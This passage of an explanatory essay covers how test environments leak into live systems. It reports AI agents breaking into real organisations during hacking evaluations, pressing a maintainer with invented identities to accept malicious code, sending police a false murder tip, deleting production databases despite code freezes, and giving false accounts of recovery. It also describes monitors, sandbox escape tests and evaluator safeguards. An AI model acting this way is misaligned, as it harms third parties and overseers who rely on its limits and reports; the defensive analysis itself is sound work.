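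The acts might not have been acceptable even in a simulation. A simulated company has no customers to hurt, but the research model thought that the machines it attacked belonged to other contestants' exercises, and it is not obvious that a contestant may break into those. More importantly, a model that cannot reliably distinguish a simulation from the real world will sometimes apply its rule for simulations to real people, so "anything goes in a simulation" is a dangerous rule even for a model that is nearly always right. If one apparent simulation in 100,000 were real, to use an invented figure, 481 million apparent simulations would include about 4,800 real cases.

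The moral principle in the last premise confuses whether an act was wrong with whether the actor deserves blame for it. A reasonable mistake can remove the blame, but it does not restore the security firm's privacy or mean that the firm had agreed to the break-in. The firm can fairly demand an explanation and repairs, whatever the model believed. Some philosophers would reply that whether an act is wrong depends on what the actor had reason to think. They would then need another term for what happened to the firm, and the firm would still be owed the same repairs.

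In *Aketepe v. United States* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the Muavenet launch was not intentional, but this left open who was at fault. The Navy did not punish the sailors who had fired, but it disciplined the captain, four other officers and three enlisted men. About 300 Turkish sailors sued the United States over the deaths and injuries. Judge Black, writing for the appeals court, held that the case raised a political question that courts could not decide, so the Turkish sailors got no ruling on fault.

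It is debatable whether an AI model can deserve blame, but developers have a more practical reason to care about the argument, because an honest mistake and a biased one need different remedies. If false information was the whole problem, an accurate prompt should solve it. That might well have been enough for Opus 4.7, which left the company alone when a note prohibited access. Mythos 5 was harder to correct, and three turns after a reminder of its limits, it continued more often than it stopped.

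## Barriers between test and live, and their cost in realism

A reminder kept Mythos 5 within its task for only a few turns. Other barriers keep working whether or not anyone remembers them, so one way to rank barriers is by how much still has to go right once they are in place. Almost nothing more has to go right for a disconnected cable to work, whereas a label works only if every recipient reads it and acts on it every time.

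### Six barriers, from cables to instructions

The strongest barrier is to remove or disconnect the part that acts on the world. A crew swaps a missile for a simulator, an electrician unplugs a siren, or a laboratory runs an AI model on a machine with no network connection. Commands entered at the console then can't reach anything live. The barrier can fail if there is another link nobody knew about, or if someone who thinks the emergency is real reconnects the part. It is also a likely cause of failures to act when action is needed, because it can stay in place after the test. A siren that is still unplugged in the evening won't warn anyone of a tornado.

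A one-way data link lets a test receive live data without being able to send anything back. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at the live end and only a receiver at the test end, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. The hardware makes the test an "invisible" user in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, one who can see without being seen. The drawback is that most network software relies on acknowledgements. Without them, the sender can't detect lost messages, so it has to send everything several times or add enough spare data for the receiver to fill the gaps. Isolation mostly fails when people add other paths around the link, such as a second cable for maintenance or a memory stick that carries results back. The link also has to run from live to test, because one running the other way would still have carried NORAD's simulated missiles into the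 live system.

Separate networks and credentials give similar protection. A firewall drops traffic from the test network, and the live system rejects the test account's password. This would have saved the databases that GitHub and Travis CI erased. But the protection depends on settings that an administrator can undo with one edit, and an open connection makes no visible difference until something uses it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. If an engineer forgets a rule there, the test can't reach something it needs and somebody reports the problem, which doesn't happen when a test can reach too much.

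A limit at the boundary stops outputs that are too large, too frequent or of the wrong type. It might cap a trading system's total position, or let an AI agent contact only a short list of addresses. The limit applies to live and test outputs alike, so an enforced limit would have helped at Knight, where retired code ran during normal trading. But a single wrong output can be well within every limit, as in Hawaii, where the alert was one message of the type the system was meant to send.

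Limits mainly reduce the damage a failure can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) distinguishes this damage from the likelihood of failure, which it reports has fallen with better safeguards and training. But Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an Anthropic internal service, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier. If failures become ten times rarer but the worst of them does twenty times as much damage, the expected harm doubles.

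A second person helps if they know something the first person doesn't and have time to act on it. Automated tests often run too fast for anyone to read each command, so a program may check the commands instead. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for a model probing or trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Either kind of checker fails when it relies on the same mistaken account as the person or model it is checking, as happened to the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning.

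Labels and instructions are the easiest barrier to add and the weakest, because they rely on the recipient to behave differently. They are still useful when the sender doesn't control the receiving system. A national weather service can't build a barrier into every company's alerting software, but it can label its tests.

The table shows how each barrier affects each route by which leaks occur. "Closed" means the barrier stops leaks by that route as long as the barrier holds.

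| Barrier | Label lost or ignored | Selector in the wrong position | Dormant code | Live credentials in a test | Setting left over from a test | Live system mistaken for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator or link removed | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| One-way link to a separate test system | Closed | Partly closed | Open | Closed | Closed | Partly closed |
| Separate networks and credentials | Closed | Partly closed | Open | Closed | Closed | Partly closed |
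| Limits at the boundary | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed |
| Second person | Partly closed | Partly closed | Open | Open | Partly closed | Partly closed |
| Labels and instructions | Open | Partly closed | Open | Open | Partly closed | Partly closed |

Almost none of these barriers stop dormant code, because it runs in live operation, when the actuator must be connected and the credentials must work. Removing the actuator also doesn't protect against leftover settings, which do their harm after someone reconnects it. A separate test system only partly protects against a wrong selector or a false belief, because a person can still use the live console by mistake, as the officer in Ontario in effect did.

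### Why layers fail together

No single barrier covers every route, so engineers use several. As with the two officers in Hawaii, two barriers that each fail one time in 100 will both fail only one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and more often if they are not.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that a fraction *β* of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats them all. If each barrier fails with probability *q*, then

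> chance that both fail ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

With *q* at 1 in 100 and *β* at 1 in 10, both barriers fail together about once in 900 times, eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third barrier exposed to the same cause reduces this only to about once in 1,000, whereas three independent barriers would fail together once in a million times. A fourth barrier of the same sort would add almost nothing, and a mediocre one that the shared cause can't affect would help far more.

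In Anthropic's tests in the first half of 2026, *β* was close to 1. The environment was supposed to be sealed, and a prompt told the model it had no internet access. Both safeguards depended on the same belief about how Irregular, the testing partner, had set up the connection. That belief was wrong, so the environment was open and the prompt was false. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

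Shared causes also make failure rates misleading. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's July count of six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 4 in 100,000. This average is a poor estimate of the risk in the next run because the runs were not equally risky. A run with an open connection was much more likely to reach a real company than one in a properly sealed environment, which had almost no chance of doing so. If 1% of the runs had an open connection (an invented figure), about 4 in 1,000 of those went wrong. Someone about to start a run therefore needs to know whether it has an open connection.

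Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so the six are closer to three independent events. Repeating the same exercise a thousand times in the same environment tests only one configuration. The count was also incomplete, because the first search missed the January incident.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic published practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with some safeguards against hacking switched off. It asked all these organisations to commit to the practices and said it was also following them internally.

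- Hacking evaluations run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- Evaluators verify this configuration before every evaluation begins. Before the runs start, they also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close human supervision.
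- Evaluators confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, phrased as instructions.
- A monitor that has been given this scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The rule about solvable tasks exists because a model whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish, as the early Opus 4.6 did. The sandbox check happens at the start of an evaluation, which can include thousands of runs, so it won't reveal a connection that opens halfway through. In that case, the monitor is the only remaining barrier between the model and the internet.

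Under Anthropic's rule on phrasing, for example, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The choice hardly matters when the sandbox is sealed, but if the sandbox is open by mistake, the second sentence is false and the model has to reconcile it with a working connection. The model may conclude that the sentence is wrong or, as Mythos 5 did, that the internet it can reach must be a simulation. The sentence also gives the model no guidance on whether it may use the connection.

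The instruction stays valid in both cases because it doesn't depend on the evaluator having correct beliefs about the network. The misunderstanding that opens the connection therefore no longer disables the prompt too, which lowers *β* in the formula. The prompt is still as weak a barrier as any other instruction, and telling a model not to use the internet may even hint that the internet is reachable. That seems a small risk compared with giving a model false information about what is real.

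### Does isolation make a test useless?

The first rule has a price, because real attackers use the internet. Taken to its limit, this worry becomes a general argument that realism and isolation are incompatible:

1. A test gives information about the live system only through what the two share.
2. Anything they share is a possible leak.
3. A fully isolated test has no possible leaks, so it shares nothing with the live system.
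4. Therefore a fully isolated test gives no information about the live system.

The conclusion is too strong. Pilots train for engine fires in simulators bolted to the floor, and what they learn works in the air. So at least one premise is false, or the argument uses a word in two senses.

A simulator's cockpit has the same layout as the aircraft's, and this shared design makes the training informative. But a leak between test and live can occur only through a physical part or stored record that both sides use, and a design can be copied without sharing either. For example, the computers at NORAD's offsite test facility did the same job as those in Cheyenne Mountain but weren't connected to them.

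A defender of the argument can rightly answer that a copy is informative only if it matches the original, that somebody has to check this against the live system, and that copies drift. If Knight had built a test machine in July 2012 by copying one of its seven correctly updated servers, the new code would have passed every trial, and the fault would have remained on the eighth. Some things, such as a population's reaction to a siren, can't be copied at all. But keeping a copy accurate requires information to flow only from live to test, which full isolation in the sense of the equation allows.

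One-way links are more direct evidence against the second premise. In shadow mode, new software receives the same inputs as the live software. If the test side reads those inputs on its own processors and cannot change them, sharing them creates no route for a leak.

But a one-way link limits what a test can show, because the world never responds to the test. If a new trading program in shadow mode generates an order for a million shares, the order is never placed, so the real price doesn't move. From then on, the program is working with prices it would not have seen in live trading. The more a system's actions change its later inputs, the sooner a shadow test stops resembling live execution. A program that classifies X-rays may never have this problem, but an AI agent that sends a request and waits for a reply has it immediately.

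Another way to keep realism is for the test and the live system to share everything except the final step, as in a fire drill where the monitoring company ignores the signal. This gives up very little realism, but whatever comes after the cut goes untested. In Hawaii, the drills left out the part of the checklist after step 7, and planners had noticed that this part lacked an all-clear.

When a barrier stops a test before the final step, engineers can partly compensate by testing that step separately with harmless content. A siren can sound at noon on a publicly known day, and a warning centre can send a message labelled as a test over the real lines. If one test covers everything up to the transmitter and another covers everything from the transmitter onwards, the connection between the two parts may still hide a fault, so the tests should overlap by at least one step. Missiles are harder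 to test this way because the only complete test of the final step is to fire one on a range.

The argument fails as a proof, but isolation can still make a test less realistic. Where nobody can make a good copy of the live environment and the system's actions affect its later inputs, a realistic test has to interact with the real world, and the organisers have to choose which barriers to put behind it.

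### What models do differently in tests

For AI models, the effect of lost realism can be partly measured. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in ordinary use. In the evaluations, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond.

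All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable real use, some of them substantially less. This is the opposite of the common fear that models behave well when they detect a test and worse when nobody is checking. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

In one experiment, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. This is mildly encouraging for people who build isolated tests, because a model may well detect that a sealed environment is artificial, and that seems to matter less than misjudging the test's purpose. The experiment covered responses to warnings and obstacles in OpenAI's evaluations, so the result may not apply to hacking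 exercises.

Anthropic's rule about scope has a drawback. If a model has just read a precise list of limits, the test measures whether it obeys stated limits. Evaluators may also want to know what it does when nobody has thought to state them.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise for which it chose realism over isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the models open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a capable human attacker could do. The models' developers had let AISI switch off their misuse filters.

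AISI ran seven models through the exercise 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions against real people and organisations that were outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

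Models acted out of scope in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, which is nearly 2,000 times the average rate in Anthropic's July review. The comparison is rough because AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted systems that its models had broken into. It still shows that the average was a poor guide to runs with an open connection and a difficult task. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and apparently acted out of scope in nine of them, or about one in five. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing out of scope in their 44 runs.

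Those nine runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but one run could still affect the next through the open internet. Rushby's rule about shared storage locations applies here to a website that neither side owned.

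AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The agents had no instructions to leave real people alone, because these had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, since agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed.

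AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself. General security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The case for AISI's open connection is that it revealed autonomy and deception that AISI says it had never seen so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A sealed test might have missed them. Anthropic later tried to reproduce such behaviour on a simulated internet and ran into this problem, because every model that did severe harm had first noticed that something was fake.

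But AISI could have provided much of what it wanted from the internet without giving the agents live access. The agents could have downloaded tools from a local copy of the public software repositories and read saved web pages. A local copy goes out of date and will lack something that an agent asks for, but this is a modest loss. Only contact with real people requires the live internet, and AISI did not intend to test the models on real people.

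AISI seems to have reached a similar view. It is adding what it calls fine-grained network controls to its hacking exercises, which its other evaluations already had, and will now require staff to justify any internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Anthropic turns off the internet

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than AISI by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions on websites or submitted sensitive forms that they should not have. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's response, which is to keep access off until it confirms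 that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these".

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated task. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

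Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but they didn't bar it from sending a form. A list of prohibited actions protects only against what its author thought of. A list of permitted actions, as in the August rules, would probably have prevented the tip. But those rules were for hacking evaluations, and a small model filling in example forms would not have looked much like one.

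Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, according to police records, the tip had been marked as spam and never passed on. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and about nine more to tell the police.

Fortune also reports that a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submission. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) may refer to the same case when it mentions 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. The test was meant to cut only the final step, but apparently only an instruction prevented submission. With a saved copy of the form that had no connection to the government server, the model could have pressed the button without submitting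 anything.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. The impact was minimal, but in Philadelphia that was partly because of a spam filter. A false lead in a murder case could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

Turning off the internet replaces an instruction with the strongest barrier in the ranking, but it has drawbacks. Anthropic has taken some evaluations that used public websites offline, and has stopped running others. The loss of realism is probably small for tasks like Haiku's, but it will be larger for tests of how well a model researches current events.

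How long the cut-off lasts depends on what Anthropic accepts as proof that its monitoring works. Its new tools blocked every case in the October report when the company tried them. That is the least one would expect, because the company already knew about those cases. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent new cases, statisticians can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about

> 3 / *n*

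of such cases. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, Anthropic would need about 3,000 new cases without a miss, and they would have to differ from one another as much as future cases will. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, argued that the disclosure shows a need for outside verification, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Adding barriers can also make an accident more likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan developed this argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. The 2004 paper describes three ways extra safeguards can backfire.

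A safeguard can cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Adding guards can similarly increase the risk of theft, because any of them might be a thief. If, hypothetically, one guard in 1,000 would help steal nuclear material, a site with five guards has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, and a site with 50 has about a 5% chance.

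People may also be less careful when they expect others to catch their mistakes. The Helios pilots went through several checks, and each made the next seem less necessary. An organisation that feels safer may also take more risks. For example, a crew that trusts that a missile is disconnected may start to practise the whole launch sequence.

Anthropic's August measures offer two examples of the first problem. Asking a model to try to leave its sandbox is a good way to find weaknesses, but it also asks the model to do what the sandbox should prevent. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to run such tests without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. When the company added a monitor to some of its training environments, it had to modify the monitor because training could otherwise have rewarded the model for evading it and taught the model to hide.

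Sagan's critics from high-reliability theory point to organisations such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents and rely heavily on overlapping checks. The United States has also never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan answers that the archives contain far more close calls than the official record suggested, so luck may explain part of the good result. Both sides can cite the false alarm of November 1979, because test equipment helped to cause it and a separate source of data ended it within minutes.

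That example suggests a better reply to Sagan: the problems he describes are worst when the added safeguard resembles the existing ones. Two officers who hear the same recording can make the same mistake, and each may rely on the other. Radar data that bypassed NORAD's computers did not have this weakness.

Whether to add another barrier also depends on how much risk remains. Let *a* be the chance of a leak with the present barriers, *s* the share of those leaks that the new barrier would stop, and *n* the chance that the new barrier causes an equally bad failure of its own. It makes the system safer only if

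> *s* × *a* > *n*.

Suppose a new barrier stops nine leaks in ten and causes a failure once in 10,000 tests. If leaks happen once in 100 tests, it prevents 90 leaks for every failure it causes. If earlier barriers have already reduced leaks to one in 10,000 tests, it prevents an average of only 0.9 leaks for every failure it causes.

Unplugging a connection does well by this measure, because an unplugged cable is very unlikely to trigger an unwanted action. Nearly all the new failures it can cause are actions that don't happen when they should, so somebody has to check after the test that the siren is plugged in again.

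## How a preview of an AI plan could act on the world

An AI agent that manages a live system must eventually be connected to it. One precaution is to have the agent write a plan, preview it in a simulation or dry run, and execute it only if the predicted result looks right. But the preview is itself a test mode, so its isolation can also fail, allowing it to change the live system.

### From proposal to execution

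An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests such as "set pump B to half speed" that ordinary software passes on to a device or service. A plan is a list of these calls, and it goes through four stages:

1. The model proposes the plan.
2. A preview program runs the calls on simulated tools, or asks the real tools what they would do.
3. A person or another program judges the predicted result.
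4. If the judge approves, the agent sends the calls to the live tools.

The judge's decision is the approval step, and it is the only thing allowed to influence live execution. So if the judge rejects the plan, the live system must behave as though nobody had previewed it.

An agent's calls are harder to simulate than an ordinary program's. An engineer can list every call a payroll program makes and write a harmless stand-in for each, but a coding agent can write a new script or send a request that nobody foresaw, so no list of stand-ins is complete. The preview is safe only if any call without a stand-in fails, which the engineer can arrange in advance.

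### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business company SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the company's entire database, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible.

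The agent skipped the preview, so this was not a case of a preview affecting the live system. Lemkin's approval step was an instruction, and the agent had enough access to act without following it. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that development and production originally shared one database, which made changes simpler. A separate development password would have helped little with that design, because it would have opened the same database.

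Accounts differ on how serious the loss was. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Masad said Replit could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* dismisses the affair as a social media storm and suggests that Lemkin should have read the manual before believing the agent. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack's criticism about the recovery is fair, but Masad had already conceded that isolation had failed.

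SaaStr also complained that users could not work out ideas without risking changes to live code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Masad promised a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit (2025) announced its Plan mode on 5 September, seven weeks after Lemkin's post.

The separate databases are the better protection. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can read production data only through a read-only copy. If an agent with this access ignores an instruction to plan, it can damage the development data but not the live data.

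Replit also warns that a developer's command line may show an environment setting of "production" while it is using the development database, because the setting describes Replit's own platform. A test tool that refuses to run when it finds that word would stop unnecessarily, and a developer who gets used to overriding it may also override it on a system where the label is correct.

### What a planning mode prevents

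A planning mode can withhold every tool that would let the agent change anything, or it can leave those tools available and ask the agent not to use them. Users may be unable to tell from the screen which kind they have.

Posit's *Plan mode*, the documentation for a data analysis company's coding assistant, is unusually explicit that the assistant can still edit files and run code in this mode, although "it has been instructed to avoid doing so unless necessary". The model therefore has to judge what is necessary. The exception is useful because a planner may need to run a program to find out why it fails, and a strictly read-only planner would have to guess.

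Permissions can fail too. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a December 2025 case involving the coding tool Cursor. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. It deleted files and terminated programs that were running. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", which suggests that software was supposed to enforce the mode. Crane reports the case second-hand and had a grievance against Cursor, but he quotes the company's own acknowledgement. If his account is accurate, planning modes have already acted on real files.

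Replit has since moved away from a separate planning mode. In June 2026, *Plan vs. Build Mode* described a switch that let users plan without modifying any code. By November, Replit had renamed the guide *Plan vs Build mode* and was telling users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they did not want the agent to carry it out. If a user leaves out that instruction, the agent may carry out the plan.

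Approval can also cover less than the user thinks. According to Replit's *Plan mode*, a user can approve a plan and have the agent carry it out in the background. By default, the user reviews the resulting changes before they are applied, but an option applies them automatically. With that option on, the user approves only the plan and doesn't see the changes before they take effect.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

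On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company founded by Jer Crane that makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before release.

The agent came across a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

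The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his clients reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs on several points.

| Question | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
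|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had less access? | No, every Railway token gave full access | Yes, narrower tokens existed, but Railway had not made the choice obvious |
| Did the deletion destroy the backups? | Yes, because Railway kept them in the same volume | It made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site |
| Could Railway recover the data? | Railway had no answer after more than 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

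Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that PocketOS got its data back, so the permanent loss Crane feared did not happen. He seems to have been wrong about which tokens Railway offered, but Abdelwahab's account supports him on the token he was led to create. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

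Crane gives a lot of weight to the agent's written "confession", in which it said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. If that is true, the agent had a false belief about where its command would act. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so it may not reflect real understanding. Replit's agent had been wrong even about a rollback, which is easy to check. The agent's false belief is therefore only a possibility, although the command and the token are well documented.

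At PocketOS, as in the earlier deletions by automated tests, live credentials within reach of a test environment were enough to cause damage, even though nobody was previewing a plan. GitHub's test software in 2010 could do damage only after receiving the wrong setting, whereas the PocketOS agent searched for a token. An inventory of the credentials that the developers meant to give the agent would not have included that token.

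### Calls that should only read

A preview usually has to read some live data, since nobody can predict the effect of closing a valve without knowing whether it is open. So preview programs often block write calls and allow read calls. This works only if the read calls have no side effects.

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud servers and networks, shows how a preview can have real effects. Its *plan* command lists the changes that the *apply* command would make. While planning, Terraform collects information from data sources, and one type of data source runs an outside program and reads its output. HashiCorp expects such a program to have no side effects, but Terraform can't check this. If the program opens a new account to return the account's number, every plan opens another account, even if nobody applies the plan.

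The order of review matters more when an AI model writes the configuration. A reviewer who runs *plan* to see the proposed changes may already be running a program that the model specified. Reading the configuration first is safer, as is running *plan* on a machine with no live credentials except those it needs for reading. HashiCorp documents the feature, but the possibility of an accident through an AI-written plan is inferred from that documentation.

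mcsinglewire's *Safety model* describes a small connector that gives read-only access to Singlewire's emergency notification software. The connector blocks one request, even though requests of that type should only read data. Singlewire's specification says a mode of this request can "simulate answers" and work out who the recipients would be. The connector's developer found that wording too ambiguous to trust. Blocking the request gives up one source of information, but that is better than risking an accidental alert to a whole building.

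Agents have also made changes when users asked them only to look. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's help forum, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent, asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database, set up a new one and replaced the disk with an empty one. The old disk held about 400 megabytes of backups. The post has no public reply, so only the user's account is available. That account is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that this agent submits all destructive operations for review, unless Railway added the review later.

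### Tools with no simulated version

UniteLabs makes software for controlling laboratory robots that move liquids between small wells. A researcher can replace the robot with a "mock", a software stand-in that tracks the volume in every well. A full run on the mock catches errors, such as drawing more liquid than a well contains, before any real liquid moves. UniteLabs suggests using a flag in the code to choose between the mock and the real robot, with the rest of the code unchanged.

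That flag selects the mode only for devices that the programmer has connected to it. UniteLabs provides a mock for each liquid handler it supports. Suppose an experiment also uses another company's centrifuge, which has no mock. Unless the programmer adds a rule for the centrifuge, its code is the same in both modes, so a preview of the experiment will start the real machine. This failure is inferred from how such software works. The nearest documented accident is probably the one at Cambridge, where a restoration procedure's default target had become the live site.

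A small rate of such gaps adds up over a long plan. If each call has an independent chance *g* of having no simulated version, the chance that a plan of *n* calls contains at least one is

> 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ.

If *g* is 1 in 100, this probability is about 11% for a plan of 12 calls and 63% for a plan of 100. The calls in a real plan are not independent, because plans use the same few tools repeatedly. Gaps in common tools are therefore easier to find in advance, and the gaps that remain are in tools that agents rarely use.

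A safer design keeps the live code out of the preview, so the preview cannot run it by accident. According to MathWorks, the code that drives a device never executes in the normal mode of its modelling software, Simulink, and the model uses artificial or recorded data instead. Engineers must choose a different mode to run the code on the real hardware.

Simulated tools can also report success too readily. SKAO's *Mid.CBF FPGA Host Server (FHS) Device Simulation Design* describes a simulator for radio telescope equipment in which every command returns "OK" unless a programmer specifies something else. This is useful for testing the software that sends the commands, but a judge who sees "OK" can't tell whether the simulator worked out the effect of a command or merely acknowledged it.

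### Digital twins that write back

Engineers often preview changes to physical equipment on a "digital twin", a term that covers several arrangements. In a review of manufacturing research, Kritzinger and colleagues (2018) sort them by how data moves between the equipment and its digital version. In a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. In a digital shadow, data flows automatically from the equipment to the digital version but not back. In a digital twin proper, data flows automatically both ways, so a change in the digital version also changes the equipment.

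In normal operation, the return link lets software apply a better pump speed as soon as it finds one. In a preview, the link bypasses the approval step, so an agent that tries a valve at 40% open to see what would happen may move the real valve to 40%. Suppliers don't all use the term in this strict sense, so a buyer needs to ask whether anything is sent back to the real equipment, and by what route. This leak, too, is inferred from the definition, not from a reported accident.

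The simplest remedy is to copy the twin's current state into a separate model and preview the plan there. Switching off the return link during the preview also works, but somebody has to switch it back on, and the plant may run on old settings until they do.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment, makes the question more pressing. Its driver gives every device simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or write one. It also gives the agent the safety limits that will be enforced. These could include limits on a robot arm's speed and angles, according to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

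Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* does not mention a simulated mode. The company has shared the standard only with partners and plans to publish it later, so the specification may already include one or gain one later. The standard does separate reads from writes, so a preview program could easily refuse every write, as long as the device's maker has classified each operation correctly.

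In Anthropic's example, Claude worked without a preview. It adjusted a laser, checked the effect through a camera and repeated this until it understood how the beam moved, then wrote a script that aligns the laser in a single command. Experimenting on the live device is reasonable with a laser that an agent can readjust, but it would be a poor way to learn how a chemical plant behaves. In a plant, the enforced limits would be the main protection.

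### Plans that other agents read

Another agent may mistake a plan for an instruction. Posit's assistant saves its plans as files, in the project's folder if that folder has a place for them. Coding agents routinely read a project's files for instructions. An agent that finds a plan including "delete the old customer table" may carry out that step before anyone has approved the plan, or after someone has rejected it.

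The test side writes the saved plan and the live side can read it, so the plan is a shared storage location of the kind in Rushby's rule. No documented accident has happened in exactly this way. AISI observed something close to it in July 2026, when agents used instructions and accounts that agents in earlier runs had left on the public internet.

An execution program can be limited to approved plans. When the judge approves a plan, the approval program computes a short fingerprint of its exact text, and the execution program runs only plans whose fingerprints are on the approved list. Any edit changes the fingerprint, so a plan edited after approval won't run. But this check doesn't stop an agent from reading the file and acting on it with its own tools. To prevent that, rejected and pending plans must be stored where agents with live access can't read them.

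### Twelve calls at a water plant

Suppose an AI agent helps to run a plant that treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. A chlorine pump adds 2,000 grams an hour, or 2 grams per cubic metre. Pump B needs maintenance, so the agent proposes a plan of 12 tool calls to halve the plant's hourly output and the amount of chlorine added each hour. Every tool has a simulated version except the chlorine pump, which engineers replaced last month. The preview program sends any call with no simulated version to the real tool. All the figures are invented.

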